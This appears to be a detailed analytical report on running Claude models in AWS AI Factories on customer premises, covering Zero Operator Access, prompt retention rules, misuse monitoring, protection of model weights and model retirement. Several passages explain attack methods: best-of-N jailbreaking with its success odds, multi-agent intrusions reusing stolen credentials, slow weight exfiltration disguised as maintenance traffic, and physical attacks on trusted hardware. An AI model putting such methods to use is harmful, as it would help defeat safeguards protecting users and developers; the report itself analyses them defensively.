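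### What version 7 adds

Most of what AWS has published about Nitro v7 concerns speed. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as version 6. It also handles 50% more packets per second and passes messages at ten times the rate. These gains speed up traffic between chips but don't affect who can read a prompt. On security, Garman told the conference only that AWS continued to "deliver outstanding security and operational performance".

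In its announcement about Claude, Amazon writes that Nitro v7 "provides Zero Operator Access for AWS Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs". Earlier versions may have protected these accelerators less well, or Amazon may be describing a protection that already existed. Amazon has said elsewhere that all its Nvidia and Trainium servers are built on Nitro, so the older ones had at least some of its protections. A buyer would need a technical description of v7 to know what has changed.

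It's also uncertain which AI Factories have the new cards. In the keynote, Garman linked them to servers with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, while AWS's FAQ for AI Factories lists older Nvidia systems. AWS may fit the new cards to those systems too. An organisation whose AI Factory dates from before December 2026 probably has an earlier version of the cards, and should ask whether AWS will replace them before it switches Claude on.

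### What does Zero Operator Access cover?

Amazon claims Zero Operator Access for the chips and says Bedrock "also supports Zero Operator Access during inference". The bank needs both claims to be true. Nitro keeps AWS's maintenance staff out of a virtual machine, but whoever controls the machine can normally log in to it, as a bank's engineers do with servers they rent. AWS controls the machines that run Bedrock, and Nitro wouldn't stop Bedrock's engineers from using a login if they had one, so AWS has to build Bedrock without one.

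The words "during inference" limit the claim to the seconds in which Claude reads the loan file and writes the summary, so it doesn't cover any copy that AWS stores afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes Zero Operator Access "subject to" checks for abuse of particular models and for child sexual abuse material. If Bedrock detects an image that appears to be such material, it may block the request, and AWS may store the image, review it and report it to the authorities. The document doesn't mention AI Factories, so it's unclear whether or how AWS would do this in a customer's building.

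News reports describe the protection more broadly. Сизов writes that Nitro v7 prevents both AWS and the model provider from accessing any of a company's data, including uploaded files. Cornelißen quotes AWS as promising that "no one, including AWS" can access the workloads. That may well be accurate for a model whose prompts AWS doesn't store, but not for Fable, whose prompts it does store.

### Logs, bills and support tickets

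A request to Claude creates records besides the prompt and the answer, such as usage records for billing. If a bank's mergers team suddenly sent hundreds of long requests on a Sunday night, someone who saw only the volumes might guess that a deal was close. Amazon's promise about "customer content" doesn't clearly cover these records.

Safety systems produce records too. On its own service, Anthropic has agreed not to store some customers' prompts and answers. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label text as harmful or harmless. That isn't a rule for Bedrock, but it shows that even under "zero data retention" there can be a record that an account sent something suspicious.

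The customer's own logs could be a bigger risk. Bedrock can save full prompts and answers for the customer, and *Enable Encryption for Model Invocation Log S3 Destination*, from the security company Trend Micro, advises encrypting them with a key that the customer manages. These logs go to S3, normally in the AWS Region, so a bank that switched on logging to satisfy its auditors could send every loan file in its prompts out of the building. It would be safer for the bank's own program to save each prompt and answer on the bank's machines.

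Support tickets are easy to overlook. If Claude fails on a document and an engineer pastes the text into a ticket, AWS support staff can read it. Nitro can't prevent that, so the bank needs a rule about what its engineers may send.

### Barrier or promise?

Cornelißen reports that the technology news site The Register finds the on-site design more attractive than a commitment not to retain data, which it calls "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Under a no-retention agreement, the provider receives the text on machines that its staff may be able to inspect, and the customer trusts it to delete everything. If Nitro works as AWS describes, an employee has no command that would show the text, and somebody would have to change the system before anyone could read it.

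But AWS designed the barrier, writes its software and installs the updates. It could in principle add a command in a future update, and the customer would have trouble noticing. The bank could monitor how much data leaves the installation, but a loan file is small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary maintenance traffic. Cornelißen classes Zero Operator Access itself as a promise by AWS. From the customer's side that is partly true, though the promise is harder to break than a no-retention policy.

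In 2023, AWS added a contractual commitment to its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on Nitro-based virtual servers. This commitment concerns servers rented through EC2, AWS's server rental service. An AI Factory customer using Claude also depends on Bedrock, so it should ask for a contractual commitment that names Bedrock, the accelerators and the AI Factory.

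At least one independent security firm, NCC Group, has reviewed Nitro's design. AWS hired the firm, which published its findings in 2023. It found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims, including that staff can't log in to the host machine or read customer content through its administrative commands. This is good evidence for the basic architecture, but a sound design can still have faulty code. The review also predates the launch of AI Factories by more than two years and Nitro v7 by more than three, so it isn't evidence about either. Cornelißen looked for an independent test of the protection in the new offering and found none.

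A useful audit would have to cover Bedrock's inference software and the link to the parent Region as well as the Nitro cards. An organisation large enough to order an AI Factory may be able to require such an audit in its contract.

### The retention rule for Claude Fable

InfoQ (2026) reports that until June 2026, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS's systems for every model on Bedrock, and the model's maker never saw them. This helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews.

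In June, AWS told customers that Anthropic had set new conditions for Claude Fable 5, requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and answers as well as human review. To use the model, customers had to switch on a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS explained in an earlier version of its documentation that by doing so they instructed AWS to keep the data and share it with model providers. InfoQ and the security analysts at Securosis both quoted AWS's warning that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Securosis complained that Bedrock had been a neutral broker and was now "a passthrough".

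AWS has since changed the rule, and its *Data retention* sets out the current one for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Customers must now choose a setting called "aws_review". Under it, AWS keeps the prompts and answers within its own boundary for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and it doesn't share them with Anthropic. The old setting still works but now has the same effect. AWS recommends switching, and a cautious customer should, because the old setting permits sharing and AWS says only that it doesn't share content "today".

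The documents differ on which data people may review and how long it is kept. In its retention rules, AWS says it may review data from any Fable request. Its abuse detection rules are narrower. They name Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2, and although automated systems check all the stored traffic, people may look only at what a classifier has flagged. AWS says data is kept for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives 30 days as a minimum, with longer storage for safety investigations or where the law requires it. A bank with strict deletion rules would need to know which period applies.

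Anthropic keeps a list of "Covered Models", which are models powerful enough to need extra safeguards. It added Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. No Opus, Sonnet or Haiku model is on the list, so a customer can avoid the rule by using one of those. AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose prompts it doesn't store, even if the customer's account allows review.

Anthropic adopted the rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who sends 300 variations has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A system with a month of stored requests can recognise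 the series, which it couldn't do if it checked each request separately and kept none.

According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each step could look harmless on its own.

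### Does the rule fit the on-site promise?

Anthropic says its policies "follow the model" to every platform that offers it, including Bedrock, which AI Factories use. A customer who runs Fable 5.2 on site must therefore accept the 30-day rule, unless the companies have agreed on an exception.

The current rule is compatible with Amazon's promise that model providers can't see customers' content, because AWS stores and reviews that content itself. The June rule would have broken that promise. But if AWS's staff may review stored Fable prompts, Amazon's other promise, that nobody at AWS can read them, isn't true. Amazon could reply that it promised Zero Operator Access only during inference, and that the review comes later. That would do little to reassure a bank that had ordered an AI Factory to keep AWS's staff away from its loan files.

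AWS also hasn't explained where it would keep the stored prompts. "Within the AWS boundary" could mean on the machines in the bank's building or in the parent Region. If it means the parent Region, every Fable prompt would leave the building, and customers with a strict residency rule couldn't use Fable. Until AWS clarifies this, an administrator at such a customer can set AWS to require zero retention throughout the organisation. Bedrock then refuses any request to a model that needs retention. The bank would lose Fable but could keep using models that allow zero retention.

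AWS also allows some customers to use Fable without retention, but only until 31 December 2026. This exemption is meant to cover them until they can use a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which went into public beta in November 2026. A bank that ordered an AI Factory in December and waited the estimated three to six months would miss the exemption.

With this system, no one at Anthropic or AWS can read the conversations. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Software scans a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Pogorelec reports that the warnings contain no prompts or answers, and that on Bedrock, AWS operates the monitoring and the data stays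 in AWS's environment.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 organisations, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Many told Anthropic that only their own staff could review flagged conversations, because strict rules govern who may see the information. The system meets this requirement and would remove most of the conflict between Zero Operator Access and the Fable rule.

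But those customers mainly cared about who controls the data, while an AI Factory customer may also care which building it is in. On AWS, the new system uses the customer's Amazon S3 storage, so the prompts would probably go to the Region. To keep them on site, AWS would have to put both the storage and the monitoring software inside the AI Factory. That seems feasible, since one type of S3 storage is already available there, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention AI Factories.

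OpenAI, whose models AWS also offers in AI Factories, has the same difficulty. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system meant to strengthen safeguards across several interactions while remaining compatible with zero retention. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing.

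### Catching misuse without reading the prompts

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard works even if no outsider ever sees a prompt. The training is part of the weights, so it works the same way in a bank's data hall as in an AWS Region. It's the only safeguard certain to be present in an AI Factory. It won't stop every attack, and if a refusal leaves no record, an attacker can keep trying.

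Classifiers can add a second check on site by examining each prompt or answer as it passes through. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, even when a customer has zero retention. They are probably especially important for Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and 5.1 are the same underlying models as Mythos 5 and 5.1 but with added safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is reserved for approved partners. If some of those safeguards are separate programs, AWS has to install them in the AI Factory along with the weights, or the customer would have something close to Mythos. Neither company has described this part of the installation.

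Customers can also set their own filters with Bedrock Guardrails, which checks both prompts and answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) gives a success rate of "up to 88%" for blocking harmful content, so even at its best about one harmful item in eight gets through. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to impose the same filters on all its organisation's accounts, which would suit a bank with many departments. Amazon promises the same Bedrock capabilities in an AI Factory as in AWS's cloud, which should include Guardrails, but a buyer should confirm that the filtering happens on site.

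The bank's own logs are probably the best replacement for outside monitoring. Its security team is allowed to read them, knows which employees work on what, and can look for patterns over months. If a clerk in the mortgage department starts asking Claude about weaknesses in other companies' networks, the team can phone the clerk and find out whether somebody has stolen the login. The bank can set this up without help from AWS.

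Internal monitoring fails when the customer itself misuses Claude. A government agency that wanted to attack another country's power grid would be unlikely to report itself. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has a similar weakness, since it sends its warnings to the customer. The companies could deal with this by choosing customers carefully. Their restrictions on Fable by region or country may serve that purpose, though they haven't given a reason for them.

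If AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may ask the customer to explain its use of the service, and it may suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer. AWS needs grounds for suspicion, which in an AI Factory would have to come from on-site classifiers or usage records. It sends its questions to the email address on the customer's AWS account, so a bank would need someone to monitor that inbox.

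## How are the model weights protected on someone else's premises?

An AI Factory in a bank's data hall contains a working copy of Claude's weights, which AWS has to protect from the bank's own engineers as well as from thieves and hackers. The barrier that is meant to stop AWS's staff from reading the bank's loan files must therefore also stop the bank from reading the weights.

Amazon and Anthropic have said very little about how they protect the weights on customers' premises. Amazon doesn't list the security requirements that Anthropic set for AWS, or say who checked that AWS meets them. Neither company has published the terms on which AWS holds the weights, such as what AWS would owe Anthropic if somebody stole them.

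Anthropic trusted AWS with the weights long before AI Factories. Anthropic explains that AWS operates the inference when a customer calls Claude through Bedrock in a Region, so AWS must have a copy of the weights there. According to AWS's Bedrock documentation, that copy sits in an account that the Bedrock team controls and the model's maker can't enter. With an AI Factory, AWS still holds the weights, but its copy is in a building where the customer controls physical access.

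Fable's weights would probably be the most valuable to a thief, who could leave behind any safeguards that run as separate programs and would then have something close to Mythos.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Developers normally store weights as encrypted files, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. Computing on encrypted weights is possible but far too slow for a large language model, so the machine decrypts them and keeps them in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model is in service. The weights may stay there for months, compared with a few seconds for a loan file.

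Nitro's cards very probably encrypt the files that hold Claude's weights on disk, just as they can encrypt a customer's files. AWS hasn't said whether the weights also have a second layer of encryption, with a key that Anthropic controls.

Attestation can then control which machines get the key. If someone changed the inference program so that it also wrote the weights to a spare disk, the program's fingerprint would change, and the key service (the computer that holds the key) wouldn't release the key. AWS already sells this mechanism to customers who want to protect their own secrets on Nitro machines, but it hasn't documented using it for Claude in an AI Factory.

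Who draws up the list of acceptable fingerprints and where the key service runs would both matter a great deal. If Anthropic draws up the list, AWS can't change the inference program without Anthropic's approval. If AWS does, Anthropic has to trust AWS's judgement. If the key service ran in the parent Region, it would be out of reach of anyone in the customer's building, and a stolen server couldn't get the key. But if the power failed while the link to the Region was down, the bank couldn't restart Claude until AWS repaired the link.

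Once the weights are in memory, protecting them depends on keeping people and other programs out of the machine. AWS documents this protection best. It claims Zero Operator Access for the accelerators, and it lets only its own personnel operate the equipment. The bank's programs reach Claude through Bedrock, which returns text and has no command for returning weights. However, AWS's promise is about customers' data, so readers have to infer that the same isolation protects Anthropic's weights from the customer.

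AWS has been working towards a more complete version of this chain since at least 2024, when *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS* described a plan to keep sensitive AI data, including weights, encrypted all the way to AWS's Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. That plan was for data owned by an AWS customer, whereas Claude's weights would be owned by Anthropic, and AWS hasn't said whether Bedrock uses the same design.

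*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, describes how to protect users' prompts and a developer's weights on the same machine, using encrypted storage and keys that go only to attested software. Some accelerators don't have this kind of protection built in. A companion post from Anthropic explains that a trusted virtual machine then has to guard the chip and make sure it runs only approved code. This was research, and Anthropic didn't present it as a description of Bedrock, but it suggests what Anthropic is likely to have asked AWS for.

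### How long would it take to copy the weights?

If a hacker got into a machine that holds the weights, the last protection would be a limit on how fast data can leave. Anthropic introduced such limits for its own systems in 2025. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* that weights are so large that a slow connection gives the defender time to notice a theft.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so this example uses an invented one with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file would be one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the hacker would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send it out. At ten megabits per second, it would take about nine days. The network inside an AI Factory can be much faster. At the 1.6 terabits per second that Haranas reports for Nitro v7, it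 would carry the whole file in five seconds.

A low limit on outgoing data is practical because Claude's answers are tiny compared with the model's weights. A thousand employees receiving text at once, each at a hundred four-byte fragments per second, would together need 3.2 megabits per second. AWS could set the limit at that rate, and a hacker using all of it would still need about four weeks to copy the model. AWS could also keep incoming transfers fast, so that a new version of Claude arrives in hours.

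Outbound data is harder to limit on an AI Factory than on a machine that only runs Claude, because the customer's other programs also use the link to the parent Region. A bank that copies its records to S3 every night, for example, may have good reason to send out several terabytes. AWS would have to limit the machines that hold the weights separately, and it hasn't said whether it does.

The limit only delays a theft. Nine days is long enough to stop one if somebody raises the alarm on the second day, but it doesn't help if nobody is watching. A hacker who sent only one megabit per second, to look like maintenance traffic, would finish in about three months. The limit also does nothing to stop a person from copying the weights onto a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a shirt pocket, and walking out with it.

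A customer can also imitate Claude without access to the weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The customer would then own a model of its own, though a worse one than Claude. A developer that hosts its own model can look for this in its traffic. In an AI Factory, Anthropic sees no prompts, so it would depend on AWS to notice unusual account activity.

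### What changes when the customer controls the building?

AWS controls who enters its own data centres, but at an AI Factory that is up to the bank's guards, or the landlord's if the bank rents the hall. Amazon says that AWS runs the installation to the same security standards as a Region, but AWS can't enforce its rules at the door of someone else's building. The contract could give AWS back some control, for instance by requiring the racks to be in a locked cage that only AWS technicians can open. AWS hasn't published any such requirement.

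Someone with access to the racks could take a disk or a whole server. If AWS has set up the encryption properly, neither would help them much to get the weights, because the disk would contain only encrypted files and the server's memory would be lost soon after it was unplugged. A running server is much harder to protect because it holds the weights in readable form.

Research from 2025 suggests that attackers with physical access can defeat protections that are very strong against remote attackers. Intel's and AMD's server processors have a feature that encrypts a program's memory and is meant to shield it even from the machine's owner. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to such machines and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The researchers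 also used this to undermine the equivalent protection on Nvidia's GPUs. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues used a device costing about $50 to get past Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory. Both chipmakers replied that their products weren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

If the same thing were possible on AWS's machines, the key service would receive a valid attestation and release the key to a machine under the attacker's control.

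There are good reasons to doubt that the attacks would carry over directly. *TEE.fail* also required administrator rights on the machine's main software, which an AI Factory customer doesn't have. It attacked Intel's and AMD's features, while Nitro relies on AWS's own cards and hypervisor. Chipmakers also mount an accelerator's main memory in the same package as its processor, where it is far harder to reach than an ordinary server's memory modules. These differences suggest that an attack would be harder, but they are no substitute for a test. NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro doesn't provide one, since it covered AWS's claims about logins and administrative commands, not attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware.

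The biggest difference between an AWS data centre and a customer's building is probably how long an attacker would have with the servers. Guards at an AWS data centre would almost certainly find a stranger who spent a week taking servers apart, but in a customer's building the guards work for the customer. AWS could compensate with cameras that it watches itself, or with sensors that erase the keys when someone opens a case. Banks already use machines with such sensors to protect the keys for card payments, so the idea would be familiar to Akbank.

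### What has Anthropic promised?

Anthropic sets out its public commitments on model weights in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes caused by AI. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, took effect on 8 July 2026. For each dangerous ability a model might have, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

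Some models could significantly help a person with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", named after AI Safety Level 3 in earlier versions of the policy. These protections include filters against misuse and security controls. Anthropic may change the details as long as the result is at least as robust. It promises protections at least as strong for models that could substitute for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind.

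Anthropic's advice to the industry is stricter for this second group. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND. The paper describes 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five levels of security by the attackers each could stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop even the operations those states give top priority. The paper also advises developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely watched systems. Each new AI Factory with Claude increases the number of systems that hold copies.

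Anthropic hasn't committed to level 4. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its firmer early policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

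An older list of plans shows more clearly how the ASL-3 controls were meant to work in practice. Anthropic published the plans in October 2024, described them as non-binding, and still shows them on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). No employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a physical security device, and the access would then expire. The security team would plant fake weights as bait for intruders, search Anthropic's premises for hidden listening devices and have testers try to break in.

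AWS could apply the rules about approvals and expiring access anywhere, since they govern software. It would need the customer's cooperation to apply the physical security rules. A bank may not want Anthropic's testers trying to break into its site, and a defence ministry would be very unlikely to allow it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The mitigations listed in version 3.4 include no separate rule for such sites. But Anthropic has promised protections no weaker than ASL-3, so the old requirement arguably still applies. If so, Anthropic should have a written analysis of AI Factories, which a large customer could ask to see.

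Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the security of weights, but it is in an appendix on monitoring the use of models inside Anthropic, where the worry is that Claude itself might do something harmful. The report also came out four months before the on-premises offering. The current policy requires these reports to explain how particular threats and safeguards fit together, so the next one would be a natural place to discuss weights on customers' premises.

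Anthropic doesn't regard its defences as finished. It reports that it has committed to "moonshot" research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and that it had started the projects by April 2026. On 30 November, two days before Amazon's announcement, Anthropic said it was delaying its next frontier model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to wait longer if safety and security haven't progressed enough by January. The delay concerns a future model, so it isn't evidence of a weakness in the AI Factories that AWS is selling now.

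### What if the customer is a government?

A private bank like Akbank has little reason to steal Claude. It would risk losing its licence and its AWS contract and being sued, all for a model it couldn't openly use. The more realistic danger is a bribed employee or a criminal who gets into the data hall, and the ASL-3 standard covers some but not all of these people. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the list of attackers the standard has to stop. The technicians who maintain an AI Factory and some of the host's staff might count as insiders.

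AWS markets AI Factories to governments, and Amazon mentions agencies that share one installation in "a national sovereign AI program". A government host that wanted the weights would control the building and the guards, and it could keep the machines for as long as it liked. It may also have a say in who maintains them, since AWS offers to meet requirements on the nationality and security clearance of local personnel. The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 didn't require protection against a state that deliberately targets Anthropic. RAND's level 4 is meant for such attackers, but Anthropic only recommends it.

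The requirements that Anthropic gave AWS may well be stricter than its public policy. AWS has long experience with classified government systems, and Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to protect the weights. The two companies can also refuse a customer, or offer only weaker models to a government they don't fully trust. But a new government could come to power after the contract is signed and seize the data centre. AWS could then withhold the keys from any machine that restarted, but machines that were already running would still have readable weights in memory. AWS would need a way to wipe that memory remotely before anyone cut the connection, or to have the machines wipe it automatically when they lost contact. Automatic wiping would protect Anthropic better, but an ordinary network failure could then shut down Claude for an honest customer.

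## Who decides which Claude models run and when they change?

A bank with an AI Factory can choose which of the available Claude models its programs use, but Anthropic decides which models to release and AWS decides when to withdraw them from Bedrock. In June 2026 the US government overruled both companies and stopped all use of two models for 19 days.

### Models, software and chips

When Anthropic improves Claude, it releases new weights under a new name, such as Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5. A program that calls Bedrock specifies an exact version, and AWS doesn't switch it to a newer one, so the customer has to edit the program to change models. AWS does withdraw old models, usually with six months' notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, a partner that operates Claude on its own platform sets the withdrawal dates, which can differ from those on Anthropic's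 own service.

The software around a model can change while the model's name stays the same. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS said that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health. Three weeks later, Anthropic widened the rule so that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would also fall back to Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). A program that requested Fable 5 before and after the change could therefore get answers to the same question from different models.

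This kind of change is the hardest for a bank to manage, because AWS's notice periods for models cover only their retirement. The bank could detect changes by sending Claude the same few hundred test questions every week and comparing the answers. It should also ask how the fallback works on site. If Fable 5 runs in the bank's building and Opus 4.8 doesn't, Bedrock would have to refuse the prompts that would fall back to Opus 4.8 or send them to the parent Region.

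AWS also controls the hardware. Wheatley reports that the company handles "deployment, operations and lifecycle management" for the whole installation. AWS hasn't published how long it will support older chips or how much warning it gives before replacing them.

### When does a new model reach the site?

Cornelißen writes that new models come to AI Factories when they appear in AWS Regions. Amazon says capacity can grow "to support more workloads and models over time", which is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it. KBY Technologies, working from Amazon's announcement and TechCrunch's report, still lists how new versions are delivered among the questions to ask AWS.

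Cornelißen's statement is plausible as a general rule, but "when" may not mean the same day. AWS first tests each model with its maker, and a model that runs on the newest chips in a Region may need more work to run on older chips at a bank. Customers who need a particular model by a particular date should get that date in writing.

A delay of a few weeks would matter because Anthropic releases models so often. Opus 5 reached AWS on 24 July 2026, and by 7 October Amazon was listing Opus 5.5. That list had sixteen Claude versions, going back to Sonnet 4 from spring 2025.

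### How many versions fit on the chips?

A Region can offer sixteen versions because its many customers share a very large number of accelerators. A bank has only its own accelerators, and each model it runs takes up part of their memory.

Suppose the bank's accelerators have six terabytes of memory. Each running copy of its current model takes one terabyte for the weights and half a terabyte for the text it is working on, so the accelerators can hold four copies. The bank needs three in its busiest hour. It can use the remaining space to test a new version of the same size while the old one serves employees. After testing, it can replace the old copies one at a time, preferably at night.

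If the new model needs 2.5 terabytes per copy, the free space is too small for even one test copy, so the bank has to stop one of the old copies and test outside working hours. It also can't complete the change, because three copies of the new model would need 7.5 terabytes, more than the bank has. It would have to buy more accelerators, serve fewer employees at once or stay with the old model.

These numbers are invented, because AWS hasn't published real ones, but they show why a buyer should pay for some spare capacity at the start. Bedrock lets customers in a Region call two versions side by side. The bank could in principle do the same on site if its hardware had room for both, but it would still depend on AWS to load them.

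### The life of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of how much time a bank gets. Customers could use it from 29 September 2025, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). The later dates come from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026.

| Date | Status on Bedrock | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
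| 29 September 2025 | Active | Anyone with access to Bedrock can start using the model |
| 8 October 2026 | Legacy | New customers can't start, and existing ones should plan a replacement |
| 8 January 2027 | Public extended access | Existing customers can continue, probably at a higher price set by Anthropic |
| 8 April 2027 | End of life | Requests fail |

Sonnet 4.5's life on Bedrock is a little over 18 months. On its own service, Anthropic has promised only that it won't retire the model before 29 September 2026.

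Suppose the bank uses Sonnet 4.5 to summarise loan files, and its risk department has to approve any change of model. Staff run several thousand old loan files through both models, read the summaries that differ, rewrite the instructions where the new model does worse, and give the results to a separate team for approval. If this takes four months and the bank started on launch day, it could have put Sonnet 4.5 into service at the end of January 2026 and used it for about 14 months.

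If the bank started work on a replacement on 8 October 2026, it would finish on 8 February 2027, a month into the period of higher prices. A six-week freeze on system changes at the end of the year would delay the finish until 22 March, 17 days before requests to Sonnet 4.5 start to fail. If the tests then found a serious fault in the new model, the bank wouldn't have time to repeat them.

The bank would also be safer choosing the newest replacement that can do the work. AWS promises to keep a model from this period for at least 12 months after launch, so if the bank chose Opus 5, it could count on having it only until 24 July 2027, four months after the switch. AWS will probably keep it for longer, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

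Under AWS's rules, a customer may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days without using it. A bank that had switched to a new version and kept the old one as an emergency backup could lose that backup, so it should send the old model a request every week. The bank also can't reserve additional capacity for a Legacy model, which would be a problem if the loan department grew during the tests.

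The notice can also be much shorter than six months. AWS's table lists a Legacy date of 13 October 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku in the São Paulo Region and an end date of 13 November, 31 days later. Customers in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore got 34 days. AWS promises at least six months as a general rule, and customers in most of the larger Regions got that. AWS doesn't explain the difference. Claude 3 Haiku was an old model by then, so few customers may have minded, but a Brazilian company such as Petrobras has reason to ask whether its AI Factory would follow the São Paulo dates.

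AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets different rules for models launched since 7 September 2026. Each model has a card that gives its earliest possible end date and its notice period, which is usually six months but sometimes 45 days. The bank's approval process takes four months, which is longer than 45 days, so its risk department should read the card before it starts testing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, which allow exceptions for safety or legal compliance.

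### Do the same dates apply on site?

AWS hasn't said who decides which Claude models run in an AI Factory or when they change. Under its lifecycle rules, AWS removes a model "from all AWS Regions" at the end of the model's life, but the rules don't mention AI Factories, which aren't quite Regions.

The same dates probably apply, because programs reach an AI Factory through its parent Region's network addresses. If Bedrock no longer accepted the name "Sonnet 4.5" at those addresses, requests could fail even if the weights were still on a disk in the bank's building.

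But AWS and Anthropic could be more flexible with old models in an AI Factory, because its chips are reserved for the bank whichever model they run, whereas an old model in a Region occupies chips that other customers want. AWS would still have to maintain the software for the old version, and Anthropic might want to withdraw a model with weak safeguards, but the added work and risk might be modest for another six months.

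AWS's rules let a customer keep a retired model through a "private arrangement" with its maker. A bank has the best chance of getting one before it signs the contract for an AI Factory. It could ask for each model to stay available for a minimum time, counted from the bank's approval rather than Anthropic's release. Without such an agreement, the bank can delay adopting a new version only while the old one remains available.

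### Why does access to Fable depend on the country?

Cornelißen reports that AWS and Anthropic decide which models customers in each country can have, but neither Cornelißen nor Wheatley gives a reason for the limits on Fable.

Fable's status as a Covered Model doesn't explain the differences between countries. AWS (2026) writes in its launch notice for Fable 5.1 that the extra rules for these models apply "wherever they're offered".

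Two explanations seem likely. An AI Factory abroad holds a copy of the model's weights, and Anthropic may be willing to place its strongest model only in countries where it trusts the government and the courts. The companies may also be cautious because the US government restricted Fable in June 2026, three days after its launch. Neither company has confirmed either explanation, so customers outside the permitted countries can't know what would have to change for them to get Fable.

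### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

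The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone. Its other models remained available, so customers could switch to one such as Opus if their programs worked well enough with it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. It dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

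Bedrock customers also lost access to Fable 5, even though AWS operated it there. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that it worked again on 1 July.

AWS's retirement dates did not protect these customers. In its model card, *Claude Fable 5*, AWS gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest end date and promises at least six months' notice. A bank that had planned around the card would have lost the model without notice on the evening of its fourth day, a Friday.

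### Could AWS switch off a copy in the customer's building?

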